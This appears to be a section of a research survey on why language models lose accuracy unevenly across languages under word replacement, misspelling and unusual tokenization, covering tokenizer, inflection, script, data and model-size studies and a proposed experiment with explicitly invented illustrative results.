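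The choice of scoring model can matter more than any of this. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) replaced 10% of the characters in English texts with lookalikes and other symbols. Perplexity rose from 269 to 18,581 under an ordinary small model, a factor of 69. Under a model of similar size that processes words as images, it rose only from 139 to 185, a factor of 1.3. The test covers only English and edits characters rather than replacing tokens, but both models scored the same damaged texts. If a scoring model handled two languages as differently as these two models handle noise, perplexity could not be used to compare fluency loss between them.

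The results from earlier sections do not support a ranking of languages by fluency loss either, and Arabic's apparent first place should not be treated as one. The neuron-editing perplexities from Nie and colleagues and the fluency checks by Roth and colleagues have the weaknesses already described. Lent's speakers judged fluency directly, which is the best kind of evidence, but they judged too few sentences per language.

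## Why some languages lose more than others

The order of languages from most to least affected differs across the results so far. For example, Vietnamese did worst in code-mixed text, while English lost the most from misspellings. The likely causes are little training text, small models, tokenizers that split a language into many pieces, rich inflection, script and poor replacement words. These tend to occur together. A language with little text online usually also has few tokens in the shared vocabulary and a poor synonym list, so a correlation between accuracy loss and resource level is consistent with almost any of these causes. Experiments that vary one cause at a time are more informative, and the tokenizer is the easiest to vary alone.

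### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

A word split into many tokens may be harder for a model to process, because the model has to work out the meaning from tokens that also occur in unrelated words. A rare replacement word adds to the problem if it splits into even more tokens. If this is right, accuracy should fall most in languages that need many tokens per word.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 generative models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same architecture, starting values and sources of text, in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and differed only in their tokenizers. Native speakers translated 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France, and altered them in ways that users might, with misspellings, missing accents, dialect words or a different keyboard. With smaller sets on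 arithmetic and science, the test has about 5,000 items. Few of the edits are token replacements in the strict sense.

The table shows six of the tokenizers. The losses are relative drops in accuracy. The last column averages the five edit categories that cover only non-English languages.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Tokens per Farsi word | Clean accuracy | Loss, all edits | Loss, non-English edits |
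|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 7.7 | 76% | 17% | 14% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 7.7 | 80% | 22% | 20% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 2.0 | 83% | 22% | 20% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.4 | 86% | 22% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.9 | 85% | 24% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 1.9 | 87% | 26% | 26% |

TokenMonster's vocabulary comes from English text alone, yet it had the lowest average loss of all 14. Six of the eleven categories behind the 17% figure contain English text, including formulas and decorative lettering, but TokenMonster also leads on the non-English categories.

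Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster does well because it splits words consistently. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" at the start of a text, another for "hello" after a space, and more for capitalised forms. TokenMonster limits the number of ways the same word can be split, so the model's input changes less when the spelling or spacing changes. This is speculation, and some examples do not fit it. One misspelled letter in a Turkish word changed TokenMonster's split from "sa", "at", "tek", "i" to "sa", "a", "td", "ek", "i".

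The TokenMonster model might also have lost less accuracy because it got the fewest unedited questions right and so had less to lose. Measured roughly as a share of above-chance accuracy, its loss is still the smallest, at about 25% compared with 31% or more for the others. Its advantage is therefore probably real, although each language has only 40 questions, so a single question changes accuracy by 2.5 points.

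ByT5, which processes text as single bytes, had a smaller average loss than nine of the other models. A wrong letter changes only a byte or two of its input, but may make an ordinary tokenizer split the whole word differently.

Altıntaş and colleagues' results contradict the simple version of the fragmentation hypothesis, which holds that models lose more accuracy when their tokenizers split words into more tokens. Across the whole test, they found no significant correlation between tokens per word and performance. When speakers added optional vowel marks to Farsi questions, accuracy fell by 44% with XGLM, which needs the fewest tokens per Farsi word, and by 21% with TokenMonster.

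The edits closest to token replacement swapped in similar words, and were made only in English, Turkish and Italian. The average loss was 7% in English, 13% in Turkish and 22% in Italian. Italian lost more than Turkish with nine of the tokenizers and less with the other five. With mBERT's tokenizer, Turkish lost 23% and Italian 5%, while with Gemma-2's, Turkish lost 8% and Italian 40%. The models had trained on the same languages in the same proportions, so the choice of tokenizer may be enough to reverse the order of two languages. There were few questions, though, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance.

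### The same words in different tokens

Replacing a word changes meaning, word frequency and tokens at once. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed only the tokens, as when a tokenizer splits "hospital" into "hos" and "pital". The words stay the same, so if a model misses a question it answered correctly with the usual tokens, a bad synonym or a wrong ending cannot be the cause. The test measures how much a model depends on the usual way of splitting text.

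Their study, from July 2026, covers 27 languages, six tasks and three models: Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B from 2025. The software chose at random among all the ways to build each prompt from tokens in the vocabulary. On average, this lowered Llama's scores by 23.8%, Qwen's by 11.4% and Gemma's by 9.9%. Splitting everything into single characters lowered them by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. The software also split the answer options and any instructions in the prompt, so some of the loss may come from the models no longer following the task.

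Random splits are usually longer than normal ones, which could by itself lower scores. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated a science question test with splits at most 5% longer than usual. The table shows scores for nine of the 24 languages, apparently from Qwen3-8B.

| Language | Usual split | Unusual split | Relative drop | Above-chance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% | 0% | 0% |
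| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% | 2% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 81.8% | 79.4% | 3% | 4% |
| Indonesian | 82.0% | 78.0% | 5% | 7% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% | 7% | 10% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% | 10% | 14% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% | 10% | 22% |

Even when no words were replaced, accuracy hardly changed in English and Chinese but fell by a tenth in Hungarian and Basque.

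At equal length, the average relative drop over the 24 languages is about 4%, less than half of the 8.5% that Qwen lost to random splits of any length on the same task. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore overstate the result when they write that the loss largely persists. Length may account for some of the difference, but a split of nearly the normal length must also keep more of the normal tokens, so this test cannot separate the two effects.

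They also report that more fragmented languages are more sensitive. Their supporting regressions compare questions within each of four languages. Questions with more tokens per word were more likely to fail after the change, with a strong effect in English and Chinese and a weak one in Italian and Basque. These results do not show that a more fragmented language loses more than a less fragmented one.

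Gujarati is a difficult case for Ghosh and Jyothi's claim. Qwen's tokenizer already splits it almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible splits, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's tokenizer. Qwen lost 3% of its accuracy in Gujarati and Gemma lost 7%, but Qwen's loss is small at least partly because the software had so few alternative splits to use. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main results.

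In a different kind of test, which matched sentences with their translations by comparing the models' internal representations, Thai was the language most sensitive to unusual tokens with all three models. Thai has no spaces between words, so the usual tokens may be an important clue to where words begin, but Chinese and Japanese also lack these spaces and were among the more robust languages. In the Gemini tests described earlier, Thai had one of the smallest losses after word replacement. High sensitivity to unusual tokens therefore does not predict a large loss from new words, at least across different models and tasks.

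If unfamiliar splits cause the damage, training on them should reduce it. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen further on 1,116 English science questions, each split in up to 30 ways. Average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split text, but it also rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal text, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%. The training made Qwen better at the task without making it noticeably less dependent on its tokenizer. Qwen received only a small amount of this training, in one language, and more might have a larger effect.

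### Inflection

Rich inflection could increase the loss in two ways. A language such as Turkish has many forms of each word, so each form is rarer in the training text, and the word may be split into different tokens with each ending. A replacement word also needs the right ending, which simple replacement software does not supply. If so, Turkish should lose more than English after comparable changes, and giving replacement words the correct endings should reduce the loss.

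The Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") shows how tokens can fail to match the meaningful parts of a word. Its root is "saat", but the tokenizers of BLOOM and Gemma-2 split it into "sa", "atte" and "ki". The same tokenizers split the misspelling "saatdeki" better, into "saat", "de" and "ki", which are the root and its suffixes.

In the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, grammatical errors lowered accuracy by 13% in Turkish, 4% in English and not at all in Italian, which also has many endings. Changing words to other inflected forms lowered it by 7% in Turkish and 12% in English. Mistakes in endings therefore seem to do more harm in Turkish than ordinary variation does. The effect of grammatical errors in Turkish also depends on the tokenizer. They lowered accuracy by 29% with Gemma-2's tokenizer and 3% with TokenMonster.

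The Turkish and English errors also differed because native speakers chose mistakes typical of their own language. Turkish was also one of the more robust languages in the code-mixing and misspelling experiments. The evidence is too mixed to make inflection a general explanation, but it gives a good reason to inflect a replacement word properly before attributing an error to the model.

### Script

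Languages in non-Latin scripts share fewer words with English, and their characters may be rare in the training text or missing from the vocabulary. If the script itself were the problem, writing these languages in Latin letters should help.

When speakers rewrote the questions in Latin letters, accuracy fell by an average of 60% in Chinese and 55% in Farsi, leaving it not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Replacing simplified Chinese characters with traditional ones reduced accuracy by only 11%. Tan and Joty similarly found that their attack was much stronger when Hindi was written in Latin letters.

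The most likely explanation is that models have had little training on Chinese or Farsi in Latin spelling, so the problem is unfamiliar spelling more than any particular script. Lost information may also contribute, because the Latin spelling of Chinese had no tone marks and many different words looked the same. With tone marks, the loss was 49%. Without them, the loss was 67% with the GPT-2 tokenizer and 46% with ByT5, which reads single bytes, so reading bytes reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

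### Training text

A model represents a word poorly if the word occurs only a few times in the training text. Synonyms are often rarer than the words they replace, so a language with little training text should lose more fluency from replacement. More text should reduce this loss, especially for rare words.

Lent's single-language models partly fit this. Those with more text lost fewer answers on SIB-200, but the pattern was much less clear on Taxi1500. Altıntaş and colleagues used 15 billion tokens each for Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and the losses still differed. Equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal amounts of text, but the team also trained four of the models on identical text. This gave the model with the Comma tokenizer over 60% more tokens. Its clean accuracy rose from 84% to 86%, but its average relative loss also rose, from 22% to 24%. So beyond some point, more text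 improves answers to ordinary questions without reducing the loss from edits. The experiment does not show what happens in a language with only a few million words of text.

A model may have learned too little of a language with very little training text for an edit to matter. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Detecting Languages Unintelligible to Multilingual Models through Local Structure Probes* to find languages that a model does not understand. Their software randomly swapped neighbouring letters, so "hospital" might become "hopsital", but left the words in place apart from swaps across a space. A model that treats scrambled and intact text alike probably made little use of the intact text.

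One study tested mBERT, XLM-R and Canine, an encoder that reads single characters, on scrambled text from seven tasks in 44 languages. Averaged over languages and tasks, performance fell almost linearly as scrambling increased, with a correlation of 0.99. On XNLI, the models scored little better than chance even on intact text in the languages where performance did not closely track the amount of scrambling.

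Labelled test sets exist for few languages, so Clouâtre and colleagues then devised a version that needs only plain text. It scrambles one copy of 1,000 sentences and checks how well the model's representations still match those of the intact copy. Across 350 languages, a weak relationship between scrambling and matching always went with poor representations of the language, which the team judged by comparing sentences with their English translations. Many languages with a strong relationship also had poor representations, so high sensitivity to scrambling does not prove that a model understands a language.

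The experiment's measure is a correlation, so it shows how steadily performance falls, not how far. A steady fall from 80% to 70% gets the same value as one from 80% to 30%. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that a small loss can mean weak understanding.

Altıntaş and colleagues provide a more direct example with the 20 existing multilingual models they ran on their questions. XGLM-564M had the smallest average loss, 9%, but also the lowest clean accuracy, 50%. Gemma-2-9B lost 13% and had a clean accuracy of 92%. As a share of above-chance accuracy, both lost roughly 18%.

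Clean accuracy is therefore the first thing to check when a low-resource language shows a small loss. If it is somewhat above chance, scrambling the same sentences is an easy further check. If the answers stay the same even when the text is badly scrambled, the model is probably relying on something other than the words, such as a preference for one label.

### Model size and number of languages

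Larger models can store more about rare words, and a model trained on many languages might use what it learned from one to handle another. If so, large multilingual models should lose less fluency, with the greatest improvement in languages that have little text.

In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared translation systems that are all now out of date. The OPUS models each translate between two languages and have 74 to 235 million parameters. NLLB covers 202 languages with 3.3 billion parameters, and Tower covers 10 with 7 billion. The size of GPT-3.5 is not public. The researchers corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words in FLORES-200 sentences, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters, and scored the translations with COMET, a quality measure. Translations of clean text scored between 84 and 90 points. For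 translation into English, the table gives the estimated number of points lost if every word has a swap.

| Source language | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 65.8 | 18.2 | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| French | 66.0 | 20.8 | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| Portuguese | 64.0 | 20.3 | 28.8 | 6.8 |
| Korean | 50.0 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 20.9 |

The small two-language models lost far more than the others, although they were nearly as good on clean text. Either size or the number of languages could explain this, so Peters and Martins added two models of similar size that both cover many languages. On English-to-French translation, NLLB-1.3B held up almost as well as its larger version, while M2M-1.2B did nearly as badly as OPUS. Size and number of languages therefore do not fully explain robustness, and the researchers do not identify the cause.

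Korean lost the fewest points with OPUS and Tower and the most with NLLB and GPT-3.5. Tokenizers might explain part of this, though the evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 uses 4.2 tokens per Korean word and OPUS uses 1.8, and after the swaps GPT-3.5's tokens matched the original ones much better than OPUS's did. That should have helped GPT-3.5, yet Korean was by far its weakest language. The edits also differed between languages. The software broke Korean characters down into separate keystrokes before swapping them, and one swap may do more damage to a short Korean word than to a long German one.

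These are spelling errors, so they are weak evidence about synonyms. Other evidence shows a smaller effect of model size. Altıntaş and colleagues trained versions of one model with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the average relative losses were 26%, 26% and 22%. They conclude that size matters little. Random noise such as typing errors is an exception. From the smallest model to the largest, its effect fell from 20% to 9% in English and from 26% to 14% in the other languages. The larger model was more robust, but the gap between English and the other languages narrowed only from 6 points to 5.

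Larger versions of Qwen also depend less on the usual tokens. On a multilingual reading test, Ghosh and Jyothi measured relative losses of 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version, 12.0% for the 8-billion version and 10.8% for the 14-billion version. Size had a less consistent effect in Lent's results on word replacement, where XLM-R large did better than XLM-R base on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. Size probably helps with some kinds of edit, but these results don't show that it brings weaker languages level with English.

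### Poorer replacement words

Replacement software is more likely to insert a poor word where language tools are scarce. A test may then record a larger loss in Swahili than in English because of these poor replacements, even if the model would handle good synonyms equally well in both.

Worse replacement words can increase the loss, as they did when Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence check. A single bad word is sometimes enough to make a model fail. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models failed. Both words are single tokens in many vocabularies, so the models probably failed mainly because the edited question makes less sense, rather than because of splitting.

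A language can also look robust because the software finds few words to replace, as with Hindi in the tests by Manafi and Krishnaswamy. It is therefore unclear whether a test overstates or understates a language's robustness until somebody counts the replacements and reads them.

Poor tools are unlikely to explain every difference. Ghosh and Jyothi used no replacement words and still found large gaps between languages. Native speakers prepared the similar-word edits for Altıntaş and colleagues, but losses ranged from 7% in English to 22% in Italian. However, nobody matched those edits for difficulty, so the Italian words may have been further from the originals.

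### An experiment to separate the tool from the model

A tester could separate the two by giving the same model good and bad replacements for the same words in, for example, English and Swahili.

1. Choose parallel sentences that the model labels correctly in both languages, with similar probabilities for the correct label. This prevents narrow margins in one language from deciding the result.
2. Have speakers mark the same content word in each pair, such as "hospital" and its Swahili equivalent.
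3. Make one version with the software's replacement and another with a speaker's. Speakers should pick words that are about equally common in both languages and adjust the grammar around them.
4. Fix the number of replacements in advance. Software that keeps searching until the model fails would get more chances in the language with more candidates.
5. Ask other speakers to rate every sentence for meaning, grammar and naturalness, without telling them who made the edit or what the model answered.
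6. Add a third version that keeps the original word but splits it into different tokens.

The table gives invented results, as the share of correct answers that become wrong.

| Version | English | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's word | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Speaker's word | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| Same word, different tokens | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

Swahili looks much more fragile when software chooses the replacement words. When speakers choose them, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 6, so the software accounts for 12 points. The other 6 reflect how the model handles good replacements in each language. The third row suggests that unfamiliar tokens may contribute to this remaining gap, but subtracting 3 from 6 would not isolate their effect, because a new word and a new token split can interact.

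If the gap stayed at 18 points with the speakers' words, the model would be the better explanation. If it grew, the software had probably been making weak edits in Swahili. The ratings would show whether the speakers' words were equally good in both languages, and the tester could repeat the comparison using only sentences with similar ratings.

With 500 sentences per language, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points. With 134, the average number that Lent attacked per language and model, the margin would be about 7.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Matching sentences by the model's confidence removes the hardest Swahili ones, which are part of what makes the language difficult. The tester should therefore also report results for all correctly labelled sentences.

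Writing and rating 500 replacements takes far more work than running FastText, but speakers would have to do it only once, and the same sentences could then be used to test any number of models. Testing the 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues on the Turkish or Farsi sentences would show how much of the remaining gap changes with the tokenizer.
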